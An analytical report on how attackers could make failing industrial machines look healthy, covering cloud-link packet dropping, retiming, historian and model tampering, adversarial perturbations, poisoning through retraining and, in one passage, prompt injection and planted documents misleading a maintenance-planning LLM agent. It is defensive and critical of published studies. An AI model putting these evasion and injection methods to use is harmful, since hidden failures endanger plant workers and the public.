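Many plants now send readings to monitoring and control software in the cloud. The readings usually cross the internet through an encrypted tunnel, which prevents anyone along the route from seeing them or substituting false ones. In October 2026, *Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System* (gHale, 2026) reported that researchers at the University of British Columbia had found a way to disrupt such plants without breaking the encryption.

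*ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023, since revised for a 2027 conference) assumes an attacker who controls a router between the plant and the cloud, for example inside an internet provider. Encryption hides the contents of each packet but not its size, direction or timing, which are very regular in an industrial plant. Each controller exchanges the same set of messages at a fixed interval, and the set changes when the process moves to a new step, such as when a tank fills and a valve has to close.

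Several controllers often share one tunnel, which makes each controller's timing harder to pick out. The combined traffic still repeats, with a period equal to the least common multiple of the controllers' intervals. If one controller reports every 40 milliseconds and another every 50, the pattern repeats every 200. An attacker who records a whole working cycle can therefore estimate when the process changes step, then discard packets around that moment in a later cycle. The controllers then keep using the last values they received.

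The researchers built two copies of a water treatment plant with six controllers each. One used simulated controllers and the other used real ones, but the water, pumps and valves were simulated in both. These were the results:

| Controllers | Packets lost for | Share of the cycle's packets | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 14 minutes | 4.7% | Clean-water pumping started about 15 minutes late |
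| Simulated | 14 minutes | 4.1% | A valve stayed open 9 minutes 11 seconds too long |
| Real | 1 minute | 2.5% | Clean-water pumping started 2 minutes late |

Making every packet the same size would not have been enough to hide the repeating pattern. Mitra and colleagues recovered it from timing alone in five of seven configurations, and failed only in the two where the network also lost 1 per cent of its packets at random.

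The university's account, UBC Science's *UBC researchers uncover new cyber threat to water and energy networks* (2026), states that the attack evaded the tested detectors while it was under way. The paper's results are more mixed. The detectors that watched network traffic raised no alert until the attack was over, because they run only when a packet arrives and so don't react when traffic stops. But in all three scenarios with real controllers, a detector that watched the process values raised an alert during the attack, twice within half a second. Mitra and colleagues still count these as failures of detection, since an operator would need both types of alert to know that the fault lay in the link. That standard is demanding, because an operator who got only the process alert would still know that something was wrong.

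The attack deletes data without falsifying any, and the researchers didn't test it on a maintenance model. It could still hide a failure briefly if the cloud software keeps using the last value it received, because a deteriorating machine would look steady until the messages resume. Fourteen minutes matters little for a bearing that gives a day's warning, but it would have been a third of the 41 minutes at East Palestine.

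The method suits plants that work in batches with idle periods between them, and it may fail in plants that run continuously. All the true readings survive inside the plant. The sign of an attack is a run of missing messages, but Mitra and colleagues consider checking for one without mistaking ordinary network delays for an attack a hard research problem.

### When the data arrive

An attacker may be able to mislead a model without changing or deleting any value. Monitoring software often groups data into time windows and computes statistics for each window, so an item's arrival time affects the result. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) calls an attack on this step a phantom state attack, because the software reconstructs a state that never existed.

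The models use the packet count, total packet size and gaps between packets in each two-second window. A packet sent at 1.95 seconds falls in the first window, but if it is sent a tenth of a second later, it falls in the second. This delay changes all three features in both windows, even though the packet's content stays the same.

Ennaji and colleagues shifted packets by up to one second and tested three types of model on 14 categories of malicious traffic from two public datasets. For denial-of-service traffic, the models missed 79 to 91 per cent of the malicious windows they had previously caught in one dataset, but only about 1 per cent in the other. The attack works only when a stream of traffic covers several windows and has packets close to the boundaries between them.

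Some of the attack's success came from windows it had emptied, which left the model with no data to classify. In the dataset with the large losses, accuracy on denial-of-service traffic was still 91 to 92 per cent under attack. This high accuracy hid many misses, as it does for the maintenance model that never warns.

Larger timing shifts are easier to catch. On one category of traffic, four timing checks together missed 84 per cent of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but 34 per cent when the limit was one second.

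These models were used to detect intruders in network traffic, so the experiment doesn't show that retiming can hide a worn bearing. Vibration analysis is probably less exposed, because a recording usually arrives as one block in which the sensor's own clock has already spaced the samples. Temperature and pressure readings often arrive one at a time, and delaying them makes a rise appear to start later. That lag adds directly to the delay d in the formula for a useful warning.

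### The historian

To falsify readings in the historian, an attacker needs an account that can write to it or control of the program that fills it. One intrusion can alter data from every machine whose readings the historian stores, including past readings. An attacker who raised old vibration readings could make today's high reading look normal, and would also poison any model the plant later retrained on those records.

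Even read-only access to the historian helps an attacker. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place creates a risk, because attackers can use the data to plan a more precisely targeted effect on the plant. An attacker who wants to hide a failure can use the historian to learn what a healthy machine's readings look like.

If false readings enter at the historian, the controllers, the protective trips and any screens that take live values from the controllers still have the true readings. Comparing these live values with the stored ones should expose a large falsification. A small one is harder to find, because historians commonly save space by not recording minor changes, so stored and live values differ slightly anyway.

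Database logs and backups may show who changed what, unless the intruder can alter them too. A CISA advisory (2025), written after a search for intruders, recommends collecting logs in a separate central system to protect them from tampering.

### Feature calculation

Most models work on features, which are summary numbers computed from the raw readings. In the bearing experiment by Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, vibration was sampled 12,000 times a second, and each tenth of a second (1,200 readings) was reduced to 12 features. The experiment altered the features and left the raw readings unchanged.

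To falsify the features in a real plant, an attacker would need control of the program that computes them or the server that runs it. The same program may serve a whole fleet, so one change could affect every machine in it. But if the plant keeps the raw recordings, they would still show the defect, and anyone who recomputed the features from them would find the discrepancy.

Simple arithmetic might reveal the tampering even without the recordings. Under the usual definitions, one of the 12 features, the impulse factor, is exactly the product of two others, the crest factor and the shape factor. The method that Habibollahi Najaf Abadi used moves every feature up or down by the same amount, without regard to this relation. In the published example, the crest factor fell by 0.03 while the impulse and shape factors each rose by 0.03. Almost certainly, no vibration signal could produce the altered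 set of features. A more careful attacker could preserve the relation but would have fewer changes to choose from.

An attacker at the sensor must produce 1,200 readings that yield the desired features, which is harder than altering the features directly. A successful attack on the features therefore shows how fragile the model is, but it is much weaker evidence of what interference at the sensor could achieve.

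### The model and the hardware that runs it

A trained model is a file of numbers, usually with an alarm threshold. An attacker who replaces the file or raises the threshold can suppress warnings even though every sensor reading stays accurate. This requires access to the server or to a supplier's update process. An intrusion into the update process could affect every customer that installs the update. Defenders can detect a replaced file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with that of the approved version.

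Bit errors in the hardware are a newer concern. A computer stores each of the model's numbers as a row of bits, and flipping some bits changes the number far more than flipping others. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Faulty memory and radiation cause such errors by accident. An attacker can try to cause them with voltage drops, like those in the BarkBeetle experiment, or with a program that disturbs neighbouring memory cells by repeatedly accessing the same rows.

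A random error of that size would more likely make the model output nonsense than make it keep reporting "healthy". To cause missed failures, an attacker would have to change particular bits, which requires detailed knowledge of the model as well as access to the computer. Memory that corrects single-bit errors makes this harder still. But an error in working memory leaves the stored file unchanged, so the file's hash still matches, and a restart may remove the only trace. A second copy of the model on another computer would reveal the error by giving a different answer from the same readings.

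### The maintenance decision

The last entry point is the work-order system, where someone with a planner's account could cancel the work order that follows a true warning, postpone it or change the part to inspect. These systems usually run on business networks, at levels 4 and 5, and may cover several sites. The readings and the model's alarm remain true, and the work-order history records the change, though perhaps under the name of an employee whose password the attacker stole.

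Language models add another entry point. CISA places them mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It also lists prompt injection among the risks of AI-enabled systems. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that helps plan maintenance might read manuals, suppliers' bulletins, inspection notes and old work orders, any of which could contain hidden instructions.

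Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. For example, a false statement that high vibration is normal after a certain repair could persuade the agent to dismiss a true alarm. The engineers who examined G-REDL's metal particle made a similar mistake. The attacker only needs to get a document into the agent's collection, and that document may affect decisions about every machine it covers. The document also stays in the collection as evidence that investigators could find.

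### The entry points compared

A second sensor helps against interference with the first, but if both readings go into the same historian, an intruder there can falsify both. An in-person inspection or a separately wired trip bypasses the monitoring pipeline.

| Entry point and Purdue level | Access the attacker needs | Reach of one intrusion | What still shows the truth | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
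| Sensor (0) | Physical proximity | One sensor or a few neighbours | Other types of sensor, inspection, a trip with its own sensor | Often none in digital records |
| Controller and field network (0–2) | Plant network, or a controller exposed to the internet | Machines on that controller or network | Inspection, a separately wired trip | Altered control program, often few logs |
| Cloud link (outside the plant) | A router on the route | Every controller that shares the tunnel | All readings inside the plant | Missing messages |
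| Arrival times (any network link) | Control over when messages are sent or delivered | One data stream, or all those on a link | The values themselves, the sender's clock | Timing drift |
| Historian (3) | An account that can write, or the program that fills it | Every machine on record, including past data | Controllers, live screens, trips | Database logs, backups, mismatches with live values |
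| Feature calculation (usually 3) | The program or its server | Every machine that the program serves | Raw recordings | A mismatch when someone recomputes the features |
| Model file (usually 3) | The server or the supplier's updates | Every machine that uses the model | All readings and features | A changed hash |
| Model hardware (usually 3) | The computer itself, or a program running on it | Every machine that the computer judges | All readings, a second copy of the model | Possibly none after a restart |
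| Work order (4–5) | A planner's account | Every site that the system covers | Readings and the model's alarm | Work-order history |
| Documents read by an agent (4–5) | A way to add a document | Every machine that the document covers | Readings and the model's alarm | The document |

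## How can a small change make a failing machine look healthy?

An attacker who has reached one of these entry points still has to choose which false values to write. If a failing pump's vibration reading suddenly dropped to zero, someone would probably investigate. Much smaller changes can be enough to make the pump look healthy, because a model combines many readings into one output, and small changes add up if they all push that output the same way.

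### Adding up small changes

Take a simple model that computes a health score from three standardised readings, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above its healthy average. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alarm sounds when the score is above 1.2. A worn machine gives readings of 2, 1 and 1, so its score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5

and the alarm sounds. If an attacker lowers each reading by 0.3, the score becomes

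0.5 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.2

and the alarm stays silent.

The same reasoning works for any number of readings. If reading *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the attacker changes it by *δᵢ*, the score changes by the sum of all the products *wᵢδᵢ*. Suppose that no reading may change by more than ε. The score falls furthest when the attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight by ε and raises every reading with a negative weight by ε. The total fall is then

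ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|).

In the example, the weights add up to 1, so lowering the output by 0.3 means changing each reading by 0.3. In a model with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to 10, so changing each input by 0.03 is enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. Maintenance models can have many inputs too. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) describes attacks on aircraft engine models, two of which use readings from 14 sensors over 80 cycles, or 1,120 inputs.

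Random errors of the same size move the score much less. If each of the 100 changes is equally likely to be +0.03 or −0.03, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 instead of 0.3. A model that stays accurate under ordinary sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

In this rule, only the readings the attacker can change count towards the sum, so someone who controls just the first sensor in the example must lower it by 0.6. The necessary change also grows with the fault, so a small change can hide a fault only while the score is close to the threshold. If the machine wears further and its true score reaches 3, the attacker has to lower all three readings by 1.8.

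### Curved models

In a neural network, the effect of one reading depends on the values of the others, so it has no fixed weights to add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the slope of the model at the current readings instead:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the list of true readings, and *x*′ is the altered list.
- *y* is the correct answer, such as "inner ring defect".
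- θ stands for the numbers that the model learned in training.
- *J* is the cost, which grows as the model's output moves away from *y*.
- ∇ₓ*J* is the gradient, a list that gives the slope of the cost for each reading.
- sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0.
- ε is the limit on the change to any one reading.

For each reading, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong, then moves it in that direction by the full ε. For the linear score, this gives exactly the changes in the example.

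A more wrong answer isn't necessarily "healthy". It may just name the wrong fault. To aim at a particular answer, the attacker reverses the sign, as Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, did for vibration signals:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*′))

Here *y*′ is the answer the attacker wants. When *y*′ is "healthy", the change lowers the model's loss for that answer, which makes a missed failure more likely.

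The slope gives an accurate estimate of the change in score only near the starting point. Suppose a score is the square of a reading, and the reading is 1. The slope there is 2, so lowering the reading by 0.3 would lower the score by 0.6 if the slope stayed constant, but the score actually falls by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Attackers can reduce this error by taking many small steps and recalculating the slope after each. Mode and Hoque took 100 steps of 0.003, with a limit of 0.3 on the total change to each standardised reading.

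Researchers disagree about why the method works so well on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost like linear models. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it tested were less linear along the gradient-sign direction, which the method follows, than along random ones. The addition rule therefore helps explain why small changes can matter, but it can't predict how far a real network's output will move.

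### Pushing a forecast upwards

A model that predicts remaining useful life outputs a number of cycles, *f*(*x*), and the dangerous error is a number that is too high. An attack that merely increases the error may push the forecast either way. If *r* is the true remaining life and the cost is the squared error (*f*(*x*) − *r*)², then the gradient is

2(*f*(*x*) − *r*) ∇ₓ*f*(*x*).

Its direction depends on the mistake that the model is already making. Suppose that an engine has 50 cycles left. If the model predicts 55, the attack raises the forecast and delays the repair. If the model predicts 45, the attack lowers the forecast and brings the repair forward. Mode and Hoque saw changes in both directions. An attacker who wants a missed failure would follow the slope of the forecast itself:

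*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *f*(*x*))

An attacker may find it harder to make a machine look healthier than to make it look worse. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested a model on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan engine data and the usual benchmark for predicting remaining useful life. Their attack could raise the forecast by a median of 8.8 cycles but lower it by 67.0. This may be partly because they capped remaining life at 125 cycles in training, which left little room to raise the forecast for a healthy engine.

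### Offset, drift and burst

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still add a simple pattern to the readings. Suppose a machine's score is 0.7 today and rises by 0.1 a day, with the alarm at 1.2 as before. The false readings can lower the score by at most 0.3.

| Effect of the false readings on the score | Alarm | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 5 | A steady rise |
| Constant offset of −0.3 from day 1 | Day 8 | A sudden drop on day 1 |
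| Drift of −0.06 a day, held once it reaches −0.3 | Day 8 | A slow rise, then a faster one |
| Burst of −0.3 from day 4 to day 6 | Day 6 | A drop, then a jump |

The drift gains no more time than the offset, because both end up lowering the score by 0.3. But the drift leaves no sudden drop in the record, and a check that compares each value with recent ones may adapt to it. Either pattern adds three days to the delay *d* in the formula for a useful warning. This added delay is harmless if the plant has two weeks to spare, but it would use up the whole 68-hour warning in the laboratory bearing test.

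The burst gains only a day here because the score uses only the current readings. Many forecasting models use a window of past cycles, so a false reading affects every forecast until it leaves the window. In the model that Arunkumar and colleagues tested, each window covers 30 cycles and shares 29 of them with the next.

If a model averages a reading over the last 30 cycles and an attacker lowers the reading by 0.3 for 20 cycles, the average is 0.3 × 20/30 = 0.2 too low by the end of the burst. It stays that low for another ten cycles, while all 20 false readings are still in the window, then recovers by 0.01 a cycle and is correct again 30 cycles after the burst ended.

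In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) observed this lag on C-MAPSS. They falsified readings from three of the 21 sensors from cycle 130, either permanently or for 20 cycles. For one engine, the permanent attack made two of the three models predict around 200 remaining cycles while the true number fell below 100. After the short attack, the forecast took more than 45 cycles to recover. Those two models used windows of 80 cycles, so some false readings stayed in the window for 79 cycles after the short attack ended. The effect could fade sooner because a model can give more weight to recent cycles.

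Mode and colleagues found that random noise did more damage than a constant offset, which seems to contradict the point about random errors. They describe the noise as 0.01 to 0.05 per cent and the offset as 0.02 per cent. If the noise was always positive, as that range suggests, its average offset was about 0.03 per cent, larger than the constant one.

### Poisoning through retraining

Unlike the attacks described so far, poisoning changes the model itself by altering its training data. The amount of bad data needed depends on the method.

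In the bearing example, the alarm threshold is μ + 3σ. If a healthy bearing's condition indicator has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 1.3, and a worn bearing with a steady reading of 1.6 triggers the alarm. But if readings from the worn bearing make up 10 per cent of the data labelled "healthy", the mean rises to 1.06, the standard deviation doubles to about 0.20, and the threshold rises to 1.67, so the worn bearing no longer triggers the alarm. If they make up only 1 per cent, the threshold rises to just 1.35 and the alarm still sounds.

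Other methods are more sensitive to a small share of bad data. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new reading lies from the closest examples in its training data. A few examples of a fault in that data are enough to make the same fault look normal, however many healthy readings the data also contains.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues found this difference in data from a water treatment testbed (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026). They mixed readings taken during attacks into the "normal" training data of 11 detectors. With 1 per cent added, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34, while a histogram-based detector never lost more than 0.007. Adding limited random noise to normal readings barely affected any of the detectors. For most of them, the experiment split the data at random, so the added readings could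 come from moments next to those in the test. The random split probably exaggerates the danger from an unrelated fault, but it resembles a plant whose baseline includes the early decline of the machine it monitors.

The simplest way for such data to enter is through a mislabelled archive. If someone had trained a model on data from the second turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya after its repair, the model would have learned to classify vibration at the permitted limit as normal.

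Automatic retraining offers a slower way. Plants retrain because machines change over time, and a model fitted to old data may become useless. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied a detector that retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. A large false value never reaches the training data, so the attacker has to proceed gradually:

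1. The attacker sends readings that are slightly abnormal but stay under the alarm threshold.
2. The detector retrains on them, and its idea of normal moves a little.
3. The attacker can now send slightly more abnormal readings without raising an alarm, and repeats the process until the detector accepts the intended false values.

The attacker must also avoid moving the model so far that genuine normal readings raise alarms. These constraints make the attack difficult. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, an earlier version of the study, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) could poison the detector for only a few types of attack, and the detector withstood all ten that they tried on data from a real testbed. The later version reports success on real data too.

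Wear can also poison a model's training data without an attacker. If wear develops slowly enough to stay under the threshold between retrainings, each new baseline includes a little more of it.

### What a real signal allows

The calculations above let the attacker change every input separately. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, call this logical access. An attacker with only physical access can change the model's inputs only by altering the sensor's surroundings. In their example, a submarine uses a second sound source to hide from an underwater detector. The false sound must travel through the water, mix with the submarine's own noise and stay within the frequencies a loudspeaker can produce. Their simulations produced effective signals, so physical limits don't rule out an attack. But their calculation uses the submarine's noise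 and position, and an attacker near a machine might not be able to predict its vibration as accurately.

Features computed from one signal are harder to change than separate readings. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi calculated 12 features from a single accelerometer. Reducing the whole signal by 10 per cent lowers five of them by 10 per cent, including the peak and the average vibration level, and leaves the other seven unchanged. Six of those seven are ratios, such as the crest factor (the peak divided by the average level), and the other is the frequency of the strongest vibration. A model that relies on these seven would still detect the defect.

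Such links can defeat the attack in the opening example. Suppose the three readings are features of one signal, and lowering the first two by 0.3 each unavoidably raises the third by 0.3. The score then falls by 0.15 + 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.18, to 1.32, and the alarm sounds.

An attacker at the sensor is also limited to choosing the newest reading for each forecast, because the other 29 in a 30-cycle window have already been recorded. Many experiments instead alter the whole window, which an attacker could do by rewriting the historian, the database that stores past readings.

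An attacker has to make larger changes when the sensors are noisy. In the opening example, the altered score is exactly at the threshold, so with any random noise about half of the readings would still trigger the alarm. If each input has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06. To limit alarms to one reading in 740, the attacker has to lower each input by almost 0.5 instead of 0.3.

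Sensors also report values in steps. Suppose a thermometer reports whole degrees and its healthy readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The change of 0.03 in the 100-input example would then be 0.15 degrees. If the attacker edited the record directly, a value of 79.85 among whole degrees would reveal the tampering. If the attacker cools the sensor by 0.15 degrees instead, most single readings won't change. But when natural variation is larger than one step, the average of many readings still falls by about 0.15 degrees. Coarse sensors therefore give more protection to a model that uses single readings than to one that uses averages.

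Published claims that a perturbation is small also need checking. Chen and Yan describe their perturbations as small, but those from the repeated-step attack had roughly 36 to 50 per cent of the signal's average amplitude when any wrong answer counted as success. These figures follow from their own measure, which compares a perturbation's energy with that of the original signal because an attacker who shakes a sensor has to supply that energy.

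### Attacking a model without seeing it

The gradient method needs the model's slopes, which an outsider usually doesn't have. The attacker can instead train a substitute model on similar data, compute false readings that fool it, and send them to the real model. Researchers call it transfer when false readings designed for one model also fool another.

Transfer works because the attacker needs only the sign of each slope. In the opening example, knowing that higher readings raise the score is enough, so a substitute with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would lead to the same attack as the true weights. With many inputs, the substitute will get some signs wrong, and the changes to those inputs will move the score the wrong way. If all 100 inputs have weights of equal size and the substitute gets 80 signs right, the 20 wrong changes cancel 20 of the correct ones, leaving 60 per cent of the effect.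 The attacker then needs to change each input by 0.05 instead of 0.03.

Results on C-MAPSS also suggest that a transferred attack is weaker but still useful to an attacker. When Mode and Hoque designed false readings for one type of network and used them on another, the second network's typical error rose from 5.8 to 24.1 cycles. An attack designed for the second network raised it to about 31.5 cycles. These figures combine forecasts that were too long with those that were too short, so they don't show how often a transferred attack would hide a failure.

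The attacker also can't easily tell whether a transferred attack has worked, since the alarm may be silent only because the fault hasn't yet reached the threshold. Some transferred attacks have little effect, as in Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's bearing experiment, where false readings designed for a neural network barely affected a nearest-neighbour classifier. But a related nearest-neighbour method was among the most fragile when Ozbek and colleagues contaminated its training data, so a model that resists evasion may still be vulnerable to poisoning.

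## Do published attacks hide failures, or mostly cause false alarms?

Most published attacks on maintenance models either cause false alarms or are reported with a single error figure that doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures. In eight papers from 2019 to 2026, researchers tested such attacks on data from bearings, jet engines, steel plates, a wind turbine and a chemical plant. Only one paper reports how often a deliberate attempt to make machines look healthier worked, and one other estimates how often an attacker could do this. Several of the researchers nevertheless present a hidden failure as the main danger.

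For a classifier, the confusion matrix gives the number of missed failures directly. For a forecast of remaining life, the number also depends on the threshold for repair. If a plant repairs an engine when its forecast remaining life falls to 25 cycles, a forecast of 110 cycles instead of 100 doesn't change the decision, but a forecast of 60 instead of 20 hides a failure.

### Bearings: 498 false alarms and eight misses

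Habibollahi Najaf Abadi used vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University, where experimenters had damaged bearings on purpose and run them on a two-horsepower motor. The defects were about 0.18 to 1 mm across. The recordings gave 21,751 tenth-of-a-second samples, including 3,371 from healthy bearings.

The attack had three steps. A neural network, the attacker's substitute, learned from 40 per cent of the samples. The fast gradient sign method then altered another 20 per cent so as to make that network wrong. Finally, these altered samples went to other models, which had learned from the remaining 40 per cent. With a change of ε = 0.03 to every feature, three of those models gave these answers:

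| Model | True condition | Ball fault | Inner-ring fault | Outer-ring fault | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Ball fault | 1,634 | 2 | 0 | **3** |
| | Inner-ring fault | 3 | 1,463 | 178 | **0** |
| | Outer-ring fault | 5 | 16 | 389 | **0** |
| | Healthy | 498 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Small neural network | Ball fault | 1,633 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| | Inner-ring fault | 2 | 1,626 | 16 | **0** |
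| | Outer-ring fault | 5 | 30 | 375 | **0** |
| | Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 658 |
| Decision tree | Ball fault | 1,603 | 20 | 15 | **1** |
| | Inner-ring fault | 18 | 1,439 | 179 | **0** |
| | Outer-ring fault | 4 | 3 | 397 | **0** |
| | Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 672 |

The figures in bold are the missed failures. The random forest missed 3 of 3,693 faulty samples, the neural network 4 of 3,693 and the decision tree 1 of 3,679. The forest also classified 498 of 658 healthy samples (76 per cent) as faulty, while the other two models raised no false alarms. All three models mistook one fault for another far more often than they missed a fault, with 204 such errors for the forest, 55 for the neural network and 239 for the tree.

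The attack may not have caused even the eight misses. All three models had an F1 score of 1 before the attack, but that figure is rounded, and a model could make about 20 errors in a test of this size and still get that score.

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi introduces the work by warning that such attacks could delay the detection of imminent failures and lead to deaths. The confusion matrices don't support that warning. A plant that used the random forest would send mechanics to healthy bearings until someone stopped trusting the model, which is also harmful, but in a different way.

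The results don't refute the warning either, because the attack was meant to produce any wrong answer, not specifically "healthy". In a two-dimensional plot, the healthy samples formed a separate cluster, while parts of the three fault classes overlapped. For a damaged bearing, the nearest wrong answer was therefore usually another kind of damage. An attack aimed at "healthy" might have hidden more failures, but the experiment didn't test one.

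It also leaves out the most important confusion matrix, the one for quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a curved boundary around each class. The attack affected this model most. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.52 at ε = 0.05, but any kind of error could explain that drop.

### Jet engines: large errors from three sensors

Mode and colleagues tried to delay maintenance by falsifying three of the 21 C-MAPSS sensors, either for 20 cycles or permanently. The attack began at 130 cycles, and only 37 engines had longer records. The table gives the typical error in cycles (the square root of the average squared error) for two of the three networks. The convolutional network detects short patterns in the readings, while the gated recurrent unit (GRU) network processes the readings in order and retains information from earlier ones.

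| Network | No attack | 20 cycles, constant offset | 20 cycles, random noise | Permanent, constant offset | Permanent, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.50 | 31.46 | 46.91 | 85.07 | 139.15 |
| GRU | 5.36 | 17.64 | 19.30 | 35.38 | 43.80 |

These numbers come from the paper's results section. Its discussion section mistakenly swaps the short and permanent attacks on the convolutional network.

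A squared error has no sign, so the table doesn't show whether the forecasts were too long or too short. The paper plots forecasts over time for one engine, and there the predicted life jumped upwards under attack on all three networks. The convolutional network's typical error of 139 cycles also almost has to come from forecasts that were far too long. A forecast that is too short can't be wrong by more than the engine's true remaining life, unless the model predicts a negative number, and no engine in the standard test set has more than 145 cycles left. The GRU's typical error of 43.8 cycles could be in either direction.

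A forecast that is too long can cause a false alarm instead of hiding a failure. On the plotted engine, the convolutional network's forecast rose above its starting value. Mode and colleagues expected an operator to take this for a fault in the engine or the software and order an unnecessary inspection. The GRU's smaller error could do more harm, because a forecast of around 200 cycles suggests that the engine is healthy.

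### Is a change of 0.05 per cent plausible?

In sensor units, the stated random noise of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent is very small:

| Falsified sensor | Typical reading | Stated change | Standard deviation in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature after the low-pressure compressor | 84°C | 0.04–0.18°C | 0.28°C |
| Temperature after the low-pressure turbine | 510°C | 0.08–0.39°C | 5°C |
| Pressure after the high-pressure compressor | 553 psi | 0.06–0.28 psi | 0.9 psi |

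(The percentages apply to absolute temperatures, which is how the dataset records them. The standard deviations include wear as well as noise.)

All three changes are smaller than the ordinary variation in the readings and the error of many real instruments. An industrial thermocouple at 500°C, for example, is typically accurate to about 2°C. If the stated size is right, replacing one working thermocouple with another could change the forecast by a hundred cycles, and the model would be useless even without an attacker. Yet the same network was wrong by only 7.5 cycles on unaltered data that already contained noise.

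The later gradient attack by Mode and Hoque gives more reason to doubt the 2019 paper's results. It changed all 14 sensors whose readings vary, by up to 0.3 on a standardised scale, and raised one network's typical error a little over fivefold. The 2019 paper's random changes were of broadly similar size and affected only three sensors, so they should have done less damage, but the paper reports an eightfold rise for the GRU and an eighteenfold rise for the convolutional network.

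One possible explanation is a mix-up between 0.05, meaning 5 per cent, and 0.05 per cent. A change of 5 per cent would move the first temperature by about 18°C, more than 60 times its standard deviation, and could easily account for the errors. However, the true and false signals lie close together in the paper's plots, which counts against this explanation. The code is public, so a rerun could probably settle the matter. Until then, the experiment is reasonable evidence that false readings can lengthen a forecast, but poor evidence that tiny changes to the readings can do so.

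### One fixed pattern that lengthens forecasts

Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) report the clearest results on hiding failures in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*. They designed their attack to make models overestimate remaining life, which they considered much more dangerous than underestimating it.

Most attacks calculate a new set of changes for each set of readings. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of changes, calculated in advance, that works on almost any readings. Here the pattern covered 14 sensors over 80 cycles, and no change could exceed 1 per cent of a sensor's range. Basak and colleagues built it up as follows:

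1. They start with a pattern of zeros and add it to the first example.
2. If the forecast is not yet more than 10 per cent above the engine's true remaining life, they find the smallest extra change that would push it there, and add this to the pattern.
3. They cut back any part of the pattern that exceeds the 1 per cent limit.
4. They go on to the next example, and after the last one they shuffle the examples and start again. They stop after three rounds, or sooner if the pattern works on 99 per cent of the examples.

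They tested the pattern on 100 C-MAPSS engines that the models hadn't seen. One model was a GRU network and the other an LSTM, a similar network with a more elaborate memory. The middle columns give the share of forecasts that were more than 10 per cent too long.

| Model | No attack | Pattern made for this model | Pattern made for the other model | Average error, no attack | Average error, own pattern |
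|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.4% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 14.7% | 48.3% |
| GRU | 20.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 13.6% | 43.9% |

In the "no attack" column, more than a fifth of the forecasts were already too long by this measure. The attack raised that share by about 60 percentage points. An attack pattern made for one model worked almost as well on the other.

These overestimates are not necessarily missed failures. If an engine has 20 cycles left, a forecast of 23 counts as a successful attack, but a planner who acts at 25 cycles would still order the repair. Basak and colleagues chose a relative measure because a small error matters more near the end of an engine's life. This is reasonable, but they don't report how many engines crossed a maintenance threshold.

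They also describe the attack as suitable for real-time use, since the attacker doesn't have to read the sensor data continuously. But writing the false data is harder than this suggests. Each reading moves back one place in the window every cycle, and the pattern may require a different change at each place. Unless the pattern is constant over time, the attacker has to rewrite the whole window before every forecast, and can't do that from the sensor.

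### The same attack in the opposite direction

In November 2026 Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the universal attack to test ConfGuard, a monitor that rejects physically implausible forecasts. They fitted a new pattern to their own model and ran it on 10,196 windows of readings from the same 100 test engines. The attack was designed to hide failures, but this version lowered the forecasts by 65.3 cycles on average and caused false alarms instead. Without a defence, 70.2 per cent of the windows from healthy engines, those with more than 60 cycles left, moved into the "maintain now" class.

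The results differ mainly because the attacks had different goals. Basak and colleagues searched for forecasts of remaining life that were too long, while Arunkumar and colleagues searched for the largest squared error in either direction. Training capped remaining life at 125 cycles, so a healthy engine's forecast could fall much further than it could rise, and the largest error was nearly always a false alarm. The studies also used different models and may have used attacks of different strengths, since the 2026 paper doesn't give the size of its perturbation.

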